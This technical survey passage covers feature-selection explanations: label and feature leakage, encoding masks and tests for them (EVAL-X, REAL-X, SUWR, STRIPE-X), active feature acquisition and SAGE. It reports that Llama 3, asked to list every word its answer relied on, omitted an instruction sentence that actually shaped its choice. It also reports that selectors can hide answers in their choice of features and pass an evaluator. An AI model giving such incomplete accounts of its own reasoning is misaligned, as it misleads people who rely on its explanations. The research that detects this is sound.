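A selector can also mislead while keeping features that matter. Jethani and colleagues consider labels that come from a tree, in which some features, the control flow features, decide which branch to follow and a different set of features determines the label at the end of each branch. In Lemma 2, they state that masks without the control flow features then score better under the joint objective, because the predictor can infer the branch from which other features were selected. The simplest case is the multiplexer mask that keeps x1 or x2 but never c.

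Jethani and colleagues give a medical example involving troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, heart imaging is more informative about the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. When a mask keeps only the heart images, a doctor can see what the prediction used, but not the blood result that made those images relevant.

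### Judging a mask by its values alone

The predictor's accuracy can't reveal whether the selector is encoding the answer in its choice of features, because such a code would itself make the predictor accurate. Training a new model on the selector's masked inputs doesn't help either, since the new model can learn the same code. Another common test is to take a model trained on complete inputs and run it on the masked ones, but that model wasn't trained on inputs with blanks and may respond to them unpredictably.

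Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random masks. For each training input, a separate coin toss determines whether each feature is kept or blanked. The mask is therefore independent of the input, so the evaluator can learn only from the kept values. With ideal training, it outputs the true probability of each label given those values. For the multiplexer, it would give output 1 a probability of 3/4 given only x1 = 1, and a probability of 1 given c = 0 and x1 = 1.

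The table shows the percentage of MNIST digits that each method's own predictor and EVAL-X classified correctly from the same masks. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' selector, and BASE-X is a jointly trained version they built for comparison. For each method, they chose the setting that used the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5 percent of the full network's.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
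|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |

The L2X result is close to what random guessing among ten digits would give. BASE-X kept few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7. INVASE kept roughly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation.

Some of these drops may reflect errors in EVAL-X rather than codes. EVAL-X trains on random masks that keep each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, or about 392 pixels per mask. It almost never trains on a mask with only a few pixels, so it has to extrapolate when it evaluates one. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models, each trained on one subset of features, and found similar results, but nobody could run that check on every subset of 784 pixels. The conclusion about L2X doesn't depend on EVAL-X's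 accuracy, because no evaluator could distinguish ten digits by the brightness of one pixel.

### Training the predictor separately

REAL-X applies the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector learns to choose masks on which that predictor does well, with a penalty for each feature kept. Because the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, it can't learn to infer the answer from which features the selector chose. The method works about as well when the predictor is fully trained first as when both are trained together.

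For the multiplexer at c = 0, x1 = 1, x2 = 0, a perfect REAL-X predictor has a loss of 0.42 bit if it sees only x1 and zero if it also sees c. The selector will therefore keep the switch c as long as the penalty per feature is below 0.42 bit. Above that, the selector can again lower the sum of loss and penalty by dropping c.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on the three artificial tasks described earlier, in which the sign of X11 determines which rule sets the label. REAL-X kept X11 for every input in all three tasks, while L2X, INVASE and BASE-X kept it for between 24 and 62 percent of inputs. Under Lemma 2, an ideal jointly trained selector would never keep it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the cases where X11 was kept to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and, in L2X, to a limit on features high enough to include X11 without penalty. This also helps to explain why Yoon's INVASE kept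 X11 in one task and almost never kept it for half the inputs in another. REAL-X kept X11 more reliably but also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7 percent of its selections on the first task, compared with 1.3 percent for INVASE.

The accuracy scores barely reflect the missing control flow feature. On the first task, INVASE fell from 71.3 percent with its own predictor to 66.8 percent under EVAL-X, and REAL-X fell from 70.1 to 68.6 percent. The multiplexer shows why. If a selector keeps x1 alone whenever c is 0, EVAL-X will guess that the output equals x1 and always be right, but it will give the correct answer a probability of 3/4 instead of 1. A test for missing control flow features should therefore measure predicted probabilities as well as accuracy.

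Jethani and colleagues also trained the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. EVAL-X was right 54.0 percent of the time with L2X's masks and 51.7 percent with BASE-X's, both close to chance, although the two methods' own predictors were right 75.0 and 74.3 percent of the time. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. The methods appeared in random order, and ties were allowed. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

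That preference is very consistent, but it shows only that REAL-X picked regions that doctors would use, mostly along the edges of the heart. A radiologist can't tell from a highlighted region whether the choice of region also encoded the model's answer.

### Two kinds of leakage

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) sought a guarantee against leakage rather than a better test for it. They consider a reader who sees only the kept values, and ask whether learning that a particular selector chose them should change what the reader believes.

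- A selector has *label leakage* if this knowledge changes the probability of any label.
- It has *feature leakage* if this knowledge changes the probability of any values of the hidden features.

Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is y = x1 + x2.

| x1 | x2 | What the selector keeps | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
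| 1 | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

A predictor that knows this scheme is right every time and can reconstruct every hidden value, although the selector hides five of the eight feature values. For example, if the selector shows x2 = 1, the predictor can infer that x1 is 0, because the selector would have kept x1 instead if x1 were 1. A reader who saw x2 = 1 without knowing the scheme could say only that y is either 1 or 2.

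Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage exactly when the probability of each mask depends only on the values the mask keeps, not on hidden values or the label. In the multiplexer, a selector that keeps c and the feature the function uses meets this condition, because c alone determines the mask and is always visible. A selector that keeps only x1 when c is 0 fails, because changing the hidden c would change the mask.

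Under this condition, a selector that keeps exactly one feature can't adapt its choice to the input if the features can occur in every combination of values. Suppose there are two features, x1 and x2. The probability of keeping x1 may depend only on x1, the probability of keeping x2 may depend only on x2, and the two must add up to 1. If x2 changes while x1 stays the same, the probability of keeping x1 can't change, so the probability of keeping x2 can't change either. The same argument applies if x1 changes while x2 stays the same. Neither probability can depend on the input, so the selector must either be static or choose at random with fixed probabilities.

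### Opening features one at a time

To meet the condition with larger masks, Oosterhuis and colleagues designed *sequential unmasking without reversion*, or SUWR, which never lets the selector see a feature that it hasn't already kept:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Compute a probability of stopping from the values revealed so far, and draw a random number to decide whether to stop.
3. If the process continues, choose one or more further features, again using only the revealed values, and reveal them.
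4. Repeat until the process stops or reaches a fixed number of steps. The predictor then uses all the revealed features.

SUWR never removes a revealed feature from the mask, so the final mask includes everything that influenced the choices. However, SUWR must use the same probabilities for its first choice on every input, because no features have been revealed yet. This is not a problem on the multiplexer, where c is always the right feature to reveal first. On an image, the first pixel or patch may turn out to be useless, but it still counts as part of the explanation.

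Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector when all combinations of feature values are possible. A selector for three yes/no features is a counterexample. It keeps the first two features if they are 0 and 1, the last two if they are 0 and 1, the first and third if they are 1 and 0, and all three for the inputs 000 and 111. Exactly one of these rules applies to each of the eight inputs, and each rule depends only on values that it keeps, so nothing leaks. SUWR can't reproduce this selector because it chooses its first feature before seeing any values. That feature would have to appear in every mask, but each of the three is missing from at least one. SUWR is still a simple way to guarantee that nothing leaks.

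Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods for leakage on a problem small enough to compute the best leak-free trade-off between accuracy and the number of features. The problem has ten yes/no features in five pairs, and the label is the square of the number of pairs in which both features are 1. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that has built-in feature selection, all did better than any leak-free selector could. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features. Without leakage, perfect prediction takes 7.5 features on average, because a selector that reads features one at a time has to read one feature of each pair, and the other only if the first is 1. SUWR stayed close to the best leak-free trade-off.

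This is strong evidence that separate training doesn't prevent leakage in REAL-X. But the methods were trained and tested on all 1,024 possible inputs, which makes it easy to memorise a code that may fail on new data.

The next experiment used separate test data and the artificial tasks with X11 as the switch. The table gives the AUROC of each method, of a network given exactly the relevant features for each input, and of a network given all eleven features.

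| Task | SUWR | REAL-X | INVASE | Relevant features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 0.810 | 0.748 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.558 |
| Syn5 | 0.816 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.662 |
| Syn6 | 0.896 | 0.842 | 0.877 | 0.902 | 0.692 |

SUWR kept the switch for every input and found at least 97 percent of the relevant features in each of these tasks. On Syn4, 20 percent of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 41.9 percent for REAL-X. INVASE had only 10.2 percent, but it kept the switch just 56 percent of the time. Oosterhuis and colleagues think SUWR predicts better because leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit. That is plausible, but they didn't separate the effect of leakage from that of other differences in training. REAL-X's figure also varies between papers. When Jethani and colleagues ran it on the same task, only 10.7 percent of its selections were irrelevant.

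On images of digits and clothing, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X for the same number of pixels or patches, and came close to a network that saw the whole image. It also beat the concrete autoencoder, a static selector. On digits this advantage became marginal above about thirty pixels, but on clothing SUWR was more accurate with six patches than the static selector was with ten. SUWR recognised one pair of trousers using only two patches of nine pixels each, and a bag using only three patches on its edges and an empty one above it, though a person might not choose those patches.

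SUWR has to run its selector again at every step, which becomes slow with thousands of features. In the dissertation *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, Lyu (2025) describes using selectors to make search rankings depend on fewer features. The selectors performed well, which led Lyu to question whether their explanations were faithful. Lyu writes that SUWR can also be applied to search, but tests it only on the artificial and image data described here.

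### When the mask predicts more than its values

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define a condition very close to label leakage in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They call an explanation *encoding* if, for some kept values that occur with positive probability, knowing that the selector chose this mask gives information about the label beyond what those values give. They set no separate condition for hidden features, so a selector may reveal something about a hidden value as long as this adds no information about the label.

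One example is a noisy multiplexer that outputs x1 when c is 0, with a label that equals the output 90 percent of the time. Given only x1 = 1, the label is 1 with a probability of 70 percent. If the selector keeps x1 only when c is 0, a reader who knows this can infer c from the selection, which raises the probability to 90 percent. The extra 20 percentage points come from the mask, so this is an encoding explanation.

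Puli and colleagues then ask which tests would catch it. They distinguish *weak detection*, where no encoding explanation can achieve the best possible score, from *strong detection*, where every non-encoding explanation outscores every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. On the noisy multiplexer, the average loss under an ideal EVAL-X works out as follows:

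| Explanation | Encoding? | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| c and the feature the function uses | no | 0.47 |
| Only the feature the function uses | yes | 0.64 |
| Always x1 | no | 0.88 |
| Always c | no | 1.00 |

EVAL-X gives the best score to an honest explanation, which includes the switch, if masks can contain two features, but to a mask that omits the switch if they can contain only one. REAL-X faces the same trade-off when its penalty is too high. Limited to one feature on artificial data, it omitted the switch for at least 80 percent of inputs. Puli and colleagues also tested it on images made of four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and omitted the colour for every image.

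EVAL-X also has trouble detecting encoding when the selected words are associated with a label but didn't determine it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested deliberately encoded explanations of film reviews. One method chose tokens (words or parts of words) by a ratio that measures how strongly each is associated with a label, using only the model's predicted labels. With ten tokens per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7 percent, high enough that the test didn't flag the method as encoding. Because the chosen words carried information about the label, an evaluator that uses only feature values can't detect that the selector picked them to match a known answer.

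Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight times the information that the choice of mask adds about the label once the kept values are known. In the noisy multiplexer, the mask that hides the switch adds 0.15 bit. With the weight of 20 that they used throughout, its loss rises from 0.64 to about 3.6 bits, well above the 1 bit for always keeping c. They prove that a large enough weight makes any given encoding explanation score below any non-encoding one. In practice, trained networks must estimate the added information, and a large weight magnifies their errors.

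They also applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3, a language model. They gave it short texts with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, followed by either a closing sentence or one with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment towards the film and for all the words on which it based its selection. On more than 70 percent of the data, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence about swapping. That sentence affected its choice, because the model could select the other adjective when the researchers changed only that sentence.

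The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the lowest score possible for an explanation that doesn't encode. Telling a model to list everything it used therefore isn't enough to prevent encoding, at least for this model, prompt and template. A person asked the same question might well leave out the sentence too, since it contains no opinion about the film.

### What a strict rule leaves out

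Oosterhuis and colleagues' strict condition rules out some explanations that most people would consider good. Suppose a building has 100 independent smoke alarms and the label is 1 if at least one rings. When only alarm 37 rings, the natural explanation is "alarm 37 rang". But the condition requires the probability of keeping alarm 37 alone when it rings to be the same whatever the other alarms do. When all 100 ring, the probabilities of the 100 one-alarm explanations add up to at most 1, so they average at most 1 percent. Each alarm's probability must be the same when only that alarm rings, so the natural explanation can appear in only about one in a hundred such cases.

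Puli and colleagues' definition allows a much more useful selector, which keeps the first ringing alarm, or all 100 if none rings. This selector has feature leakage, because keeping alarm 37 reveals that alarms 1 to 36 are silent. But one ringing alarm already makes the label certain, so the mask reveals nothing more about the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues justify their ban on feature leakage partly by arguing that it implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated, but the alarms are a counterexample. The looser definition is enough for a reader who only wants to know that the kept values support the prediction.

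Even the looser definition has a drawback when explanations must be short. On the noisy multiplexer, STRIPE-X ranks "always c" above a mask that keeps x1 or x2 as needed. The switch c alone doesn't help predict the label, whereas the second mask shows the value that the label follows 90 percent of the time. A user who understands that this mask omits the switch may learn more from it than from c alone. The simplest remedy is to allow a second feature, since keeping c with the relevant value shows what determined the choice of value and is more informative than either one-feature mask.

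The strict condition is worth its drawbacks when hidden values must stay private. If a hospital released only the features its selector kept for each patient, and the selector kept heart images only when troponin was abnormal, anyone who knew this rule could infer the troponin result from the presence of the images.

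## Can features be chosen before the whole input has been seen?

Apart from SUWR, which reveals features one at a time to prevent leakage, the trained selectors described so far read every feature before deciding which to keep, so they save nothing when the main expense is obtaining the features. Sequential acquisition chooses each feature using only the values already obtained. Researchers often call this *active feature acquisition*, and some reserve the word "dynamic" for it. *Dynamic Instance-Wise Classification in Correlated Feature Spaces* (Liyanage, Zois and Chelmis, 2021) calls per-input selectors "static" if they need to see the whole input first.

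### Which test next, and when to stop

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of an infection. Leaving an infection untreated does 100 units of harm, and treating a healthy patient does 20. A blood test costs 1 unit and is positive for 90 percent of infected patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. A scan costs 5 units and is always correct.

If the doctor decides immediately, the better choice is to treat, at an average cost of 0.8 × 20 = 16. If the doctor orders the blood test first, the next step depends on the result:

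- A positive result, which 26 percent of such patients get, raises the chance of infection to 69 percent. Treating without a scan would now cost 6.2 on average, so the scan is worth its price of 5.
- A negative result lowers the chance to 2.7 percent. Sending the patient home costs 2.7 on average, so the doctor stops.

This strategy costs about 4.3 units per patient (1 + 0.26 × 5 + 0.74 × 2.7), compared with 4.6 for giving every patient only the blood test and 5 for giving every patient only the scan.

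Liyanage and colleagues derive this kind of stopping rule for any number of features. Their program stops when the expected loss from deciding now is no greater than the expected loss from continuing, which it calculates by working backwards from the last feature. They report that, on eleven datasets, it used up to 82 percent fewer features than competing methods without losing accuracy. But their formula for choosing the next feature does not use the values already read, so the program reads features in the same order for every input and varies only how many it reads.

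For the multiplexer, a fixed list isn't ideal. With the order c, x1, x2, the program can stop after two features when c is 0 but needs all three when c is 1. If the features are independent fair bits, the program reads 2.5 of them on average with any fixed order.

### The greedy rule

The most common way to adapt the order is to read the feature that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label the most. If x_S stands for the values already observed and H for entropy, the score of a candidate feature a is its conditional mutual information with the label:

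I(y; x_a | x_S) = H(y | x_S) − E[ H(y | x_S, x_a) ]

When features have different prices, the rule divides each feature's score by its price. The overall relevance scores discussed earlier assumed that all the other features were known. The rule's scores use only the observed values, so the program has to recompute them after every reading.

At the start, the multiplexer's output has 1 bit of uncertainty. Reading x1 makes one output 75 percent likely and leaves 0.81 bit of uncertainty, so x1 provides 0.19 bit of information, as does x2. The switch c provides none on its own. The greedy rule therefore starts with x1 or x2.

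Suppose the program reads x1 first. Either c or x2 then gives 0.31 bit of information about the output. Whichever it reads next, the output is certain half of the time, and otherwise the program needs the last feature. The average is again 2.5 features, no better than a fixed order with early stopping. Reading c first and then the feature it points to always takes exactly two features and always gives the right output, whereas the greedy rule is right 75 percent of the time when strictly limited to two.

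Greedy methods often stop when no remaining feature scores above a threshold. On the multiplexer, a threshold of 0.2 bit would stop the program before it read anything, even though two readings are enough for a perfect prediction.

For real data, the program must estimate the scores. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, a benchmark for sequential acquisition, include three ways of doing so:

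- EDDI learns to generate plausible values for unread features from the ones already read. For each candidate, it tries many generated values and measures how informative they would be about the label.
- GDFS trains a network to pick the feature that will give the predictor the lowest loss after one more reading, without computing a score.
- DIME trains a network to predict how much each candidate would reduce the loss.

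With a perfect predictor and the usual loss, GDFS and DIME both lead to the greedy rule, so they also fail on the multiplexer. Schütz and colleagues trained all the methods on cases in which every feature was known. Hospital records are rarely this complete, because doctors order only some of the possible tests, but EDDI's generative model can handle missing values.

### Planning more than one reading ahead

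The greedy rule undervalues c because it doesn't account for what the program could do after reading c. The table shows the expected final uncertainty about the multiplexer's output if the program chooses optimally after its first reading.

| First feature | One reading allowed | Two readings allowed |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| x1 or x2 | 0.81 bit | 0.5 bit |

With one reading left, x1 or x2 is the better choice. With two left, it is c.

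Feng, Li and Li (2026), in *BRiG-AFA*, train a separate network for each number of remaining readings. The first learns to predict the final loss when one reading is left. The second learns to predict the lowest value that the first network will give after the next reading, and so on. Errors in the early networks can accumulate in the later ones.

*Reinforcement learning* uses trial and error instead. In the standard version, the program receives a penalty for each reading and, when it stops, another equal to its prediction loss. Training favours choices that keep the total penalty low, including readings that help only later. This is difficult because the program can be in so many situations. With 20 yes/no features, each either unread, 0 or 1, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Some methods give an extra reward for immediate improvements in the prediction, which speeds up learning but,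 as Schütz and colleagues point out, can make the strategy greedier.

AACO, another method in the benchmark, avoids reinforcement learning by scoring whole sets of unread features. It estimates each set's loss from similar training cases, reads one feature from the best set, and repeats the search. But it scores each set as if the program had to read all of it, so the score doesn't reflect that reading c first lets the program choose between x1 and x2. On the multiplexer, {c, x1} and {x1, x2} both leave 0.5 bit of uncertainty on average. AACO then reads the feature in the chosen set that helps most on its own, so it would not start with c even with perfect estimates.

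### How large the saving can be

In a larger multiplexer, the switch consists of log2(m) bits and points to one of m data bits. Static selection needs all m + log2(m) features for perfect prediction, because each of them matters for some input. A sequential strategy reads the switch bits and then the data bit they point to, which takes 1 + log2(m) features. For m = 16, static selection needs 20 features and the sequential strategy needs 5, and for m = 1,024 they need 1,034 and 11.

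When both strategies are limited to five features and there are 16 data bits, the sequential strategy is always right. The best static set contains two of the four switch bits and three data bits, and it reaches only 59.4 percent accuracy. The greedy rule again selects no switch bits at first, because each data bit provides about 0.003 bit of information on its own and each switch bit provides none.

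Computer scientists define a function's *decision-tree depth* as the number of features that the best sequential strategy reads in the worst case. A function of depth d on yes/no features can depend on at most 2^d − 1 of them, because a tree of depth d has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(d−1) = 2^d − 1 branching points, and each one tests a single feature.

The two-way multiplexer reaches this limit, with a depth of 2 and three features. At depth 5 the limit is 31 features, which a full tree reaches if it tests a different feature at every branching point. At the other extreme, a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its five features are 1 also has depth 5 but depends on only those five, so acquiring them sequentially doesn't reduce the number needed.

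An explainer that has seen the whole input may need fewer features than a sequential strategy. The size of the smallest sufficient subset for an input is called its *certificate complexity*. The features a strategy has read when the output becomes certain form a sufficient subset, so the strategy cannot read fewer features than the certificate complexity. For the two-way multiplexer, the certificate complexity and the number of features read are both 2 on every input.

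Depth can also be much larger than the largest certificate complexity. Suppose a building has ten floors with ten smoke alarms each, and the output is 1 if every floor has at least one ringing alarm, and 0 otherwise. Ten alarms are always enough to justify the output afterwards, either one ringing alarm per floor for a 1 or all ten alarms on a silent floor for a 0. But a strategy that has to check the alarms one at a time may need all 100, because the only ringing alarm on each floor may be the last one it checks. For functions with yes/no features and outputs, the depth is never more than the square of the largest certificate complexity, so the gap can't be larger than in this example.

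### Fixed sets and adaptive choice on real data

On real data, a program has to learn which features are worth reading, and relevance may not vary much between inputs. In one of their two main tests, Schütz and colleagues gave every method the same number of features per input and the same predictor. They included two static methods, the concrete autoencoder and one that ranked features by how much accuracy fell when their values were shuffled.

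The concrete autoencoder was among the best methods on three datasets: diabetes diagnosis, bank marketing, and deaths in intensive care. Choosing features adaptively worked substantially better on a clinical trial dataset (ACTG175), on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and on CUBE, an artificial task in which the positions of the informative features depend on the class.

The test may understate what static selection can do, for two reasons. First, the concrete autoencoder chose one set of features for the largest budget and, at smaller budgets, took features from that set in column order instead of finding the best smaller set. This ordering may not have mattered much, because the shuffling method does rank its features and performed similarly on most datasets. Second, the shared predictor was trained on randomly masked inputs, whereas someone using a static set would normally train a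 predictor for that set alone.

In *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) gave features random prices and averaged accuracy over budgets from 5 to 50 percent. The static method ranked features by mutual information and had its own predictor, a decision tree. VIP is an existing greedy method, and ReMLP is the paper's own method with a small neural network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

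| Dataset | Static | VIP (greedy) | ReMLP (greedy) | ReMLP (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 72.6 | 71.4 | 64.1 | 70.1 |
| Diabetes | 62.6 | 61.9 | 56.6 | 60.4 |
| Heart disease | 65.6 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Wine | 79.2 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Yeast | 31.7 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Average | 62.3 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 66.6 |

On cirrhosis and diabetes, the static set beat every adaptive method tested, but it did worse than these three on the other datasets. Some of the differences may come from the predictors rather than the selection. When Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues used their greedy method with a decision tree, its average accuracy was 62.4 percent, almost the same as that of static selection. The greedy method was still more accurate than static selection on heart disease, wine and yeast, and less accurate on the other two.

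They give three reasons why static selection remains competitive. Its predictor can specialise in one set of features, while an adaptive method's predictor must handle a huge number of sets. Static selection also never has to fill in values for unread features. And if the features' relevance hardly varies between inputs, there is little to gain from adapting the selection to each one.

ReMLP addresses the first two problems by starting from an existing classifier. It fills in the unread features and then adjusts the classifier's weights according to which features are present. To choose the next feature, it estimates how the prediction would compare with the one from the full input and how uncertain the classifier would be. It measures this uncertainty by how much the predictions of separately trained classifiers differ.

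The adjustment helped in nine of the ten comparisons with the same unadjusted network. The uncertainty term had much less effect. Average accuracy was about 66.6 percent whether its weight was positive, negative or zero, and the best single setting gave a relative improvement of only 0.9 percent.

### Does planning ahead help?

Schütz and colleagues built an artificial task, CUBE-NM, on which the greedy rule should do badly. A context feature says which of several blocks of ten features contains information about the label. Like the multiplexer's switch, it says nothing about the label by itself. If the data have no noise and there are n contexts (at least two), the best strategy needs 3.25 features on average, while the greedy rule needs

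13(2n + 1)/16

With five contexts, that is about 8.9 features. The greedy rule checks the same position in one block after another until it finds an informative value. In the worst case, it reads 15 features, while the best strategy reads 4.

Learned strategies did not always find the context feature. With a fixed number of readings, the reinforcement learning method OL was best at small budgets because it often read the context feature, though not always first. Another such method, JAFA, never read it and did worse. AACO never read it either, but did better than the greedy methods.

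In another test, Schütz and colleagues let methods stop early on easy inputs and read more features on hard ones. Greedy methods were often among the best. AACO did well on the clinical trial data, Fashion-MNIST and CUBE-NM, while reinforcement learning generally did worse and varied a lot between runs. They conclude that planning helps little on many real datasets, and that greedy methods train much faster.

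Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, found a similar pattern with a new planning method, NM-PPG. It applies relaxed sampling, which L2X uses to train its mask, to the whole sequence of readings, so the gradient of the final loss can reach every earlier choice, including the choice to read a switch. They tested it on four artificial tasks with switches and eight real datasets. The table shows average performance over a range of fixed budgets, where higher is better.

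| Method | Approach | Artificial tasks | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NM-PPG | plans ahead | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| GSMRL | reinforcement learning | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| OL | reinforcement learning | 0.597 | 0.594 |
| GDFS | greedy | 0.480 | 0.686 |
| DIME | greedy | 0.453 | 0.671 |
| AACO | scores sets of features | 0.443 | 0.629 |

Planning made a large difference on the artificial tasks but almost none on the real ones, where GDFS came within 0.003 of NM-PPG on average. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani report that, on three medical datasets, NM-PPG learned to select screening measurements first and then choose laboratory or molecular tests based on the results. It outperformed the greedy methods on two of these datasets and performed about the same on the third.

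They were testing their own method and didn't include a static baseline. Both are also co-authors of AFABench, so this is not a fully independent check. AACO did much worse here than in the benchmark, and reinforcement learning did better. One possible reason is that their version of CUBE-NM had 7,000 training cases instead of 600, which should help methods that need a lot of training data. They also used different artificial tasks and a different reinforcement learning method, GSMRL.

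Their results also show why methods should be compared under the same kind of budget. On a noisy CUBE-NM task, NM-PPG was 94.5 percent accurate at an average cost of 4.61 when it could spend more on hard inputs. With a strict limit of 5 per input, its accuracy was 86.5 percent, and it needed a limit of 7 to reach 94.9 percent. Comparing a method under a strict limit with one under only an average limit would therefore mostly measure the difference between the limits.

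Feng and colleagues isolated the effect of planning by testing the same predictor with and without it. On Fashion-MNIST, with 20 candidate pixels and after four readings, planning raised accuracy from 39.6 to 49.8 percent. Averaged over five budgets, accuracy was 56.1 percent with planning, 52.6 percent with their greedy rule, 52.4 percent with a random order and 50.8 percent with a fixed ranking. The fixed ranking did worse than the random order, probably because its top-ranked pixels carry overlapping information, so it is a weak static baseline.

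On MiniBooNE, a particle physics dataset, planning lowered accuracy by 0.8 points after two readings and by 1.0 after four, but raised it by 0.9 after eight and sixteen. These results come from only three runs, and Feng and colleagues treat them as a sign that planning doesn't always help. They did not compare their method with other recent ones.

### Confidence as a reason to stop

Many systems stop reading the input once the predictor is confident enough. For a disease that affects 0.1 percent of people, a program that stops at 95 percent confidence would declare everyone healthy without ordering any tests. An informative test can also make the program less confident. If a test is positive for 99 percent of people with the disease and 1 percent of people without it, a positive result raises the chance of disease from 0.1 to 9 percent, so the program's confidence that the patient is healthy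 falls from 99.9 to 91 percent.

Weighing the consequences, as in the infection example, avoids this mistake, because the harm of missing a disease can justify testing someone who is probably healthy. But it still requires accurate probabilities after every reading, and Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues found that these are hard to get. In their tests on tabular data, uncertainty generally fell as features were added, whether they were chosen by a trained strategy or at random. On photographs, two methods that had each seen two patches were about equally confident on average, but one method's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely than the other's.

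## Can explanations of single inputs be combined into an account of the whole model?

An explanation of one prediction covers only one input, but anyone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how it behaves on all inputs. Computing an explanation for every input in a dataset is often feasible, but there are usually too many to read, so someone has to choose how to summarize them. Each way of summarizing them leaves out different information.

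### The mean absolute Shapley value

The most common summary takes a feature's Shapley value for every input, drops the sign, and averages:

M_i = (1/n) · Σ_x |φ_i(x)|

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but the average still combines an effect's size with how often it occurs. Suppose feature A shifts the prediction by 1 on 1 percent of inputs and has no effect on the rest, while feature B shifts it by 0.01 on every input. Both have a mean absolute effect of 0.01, but deleting A would greatly change 1 percent of the predictions, while deleting B would barely change any.

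In the multiplexer with c = 1 in 1 percent of cases, the mean is 0.495 for x1 and about 0.005 for both x2 and c. Half of the mean for x2 comes from inputs with c = 1, where its value is about 0.25. The other half comes from inputs with c = 0, where its value is 0.0025 even though changing x2 alone has no effect on the output.

The same kind of averaging can produce a static mask. In *A scalable saliency-based Feature selection method with instance level information* (2019), Cancela, Bolón-Canedo and colleagues add up the sizes of per-input gradients, drop the features with the lowest totals, retrain the model and repeat. A feature that matters on only 1 percent of inputs is likely to be dropped early.

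### SAGE: credit for reducing the loss

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a score called SAGE that measures how much a feature helps the model to be right. It needs the correct labels as well as the model and the inputs. The value of a set of known features S is

v(S) = average loss when no features are known − average loss when only S is known

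where the model's output is averaged over the unknown features. SAGE then applies the Shapley formula to v. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss, and each equals the average, over all inputs, of a Shapley value computed on the loss instead of the output.

For an ideal classifier with cross-entropy loss, a feature's SAGE score is a weighted average of its conditional mutual information with the label, over every set of other features that might already be known. In the multiplexer with equally likely inputs, the scores total 1 bit, with 0.36 bit for each of x1 and x2. The feature c gets 0.27 bit, although a filter that scores each feature separately would give it zero.

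SAGE and the mean absolute Shapley value can rank features differently because a feature can change the model's output without making it more accurate. Suppose the label is a, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model outputs a + 2b, where b is an unrelated feature that is also +1 or −1. The mean absolute Shapley values are 1 for a and 2 for b, so b ranks first. With squared error as the loss, the SAGE scores are 1 for a and −4 for b, because b only adds error.

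The rankings can also differ for a perfect model. When the features are independent, their effects are additive, and the loss is squared error, a feature's SAGE value is the average of its *squared* Shapley values. Suppose A's rare shifts are +1 or −1 equally often, and B's constant small shifts are +0.01 or −0.01. Then A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.0001, although their mean absolute values are the same. Squaring favours rare large effects, but the score doesn't show that they are rare.

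Covert and colleagues tested whether SAGE scores predict how well a model does with a subset of features. They retrained models on thousands of random subsets and compared each model's performance with the total score of its features. The correlation was 0.99 on bank marketing data and 0.98 on bike rentals, but only 0.49 on images of digits. A much simpler method, shuffling one feature at a time and measuring the loss, gave correlations within 0.004 of SAGE's on all five datasets.

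Scores based on the loss are good for finding faults. Lundberg and colleagues simulated three years of use of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but a plot of the room 6 feature's contribution to the loss over time showed when it began. The same kind of plot also exposed a real, previously unknown problem with the hospital's records. However, this method works only once the true outcomes are known.

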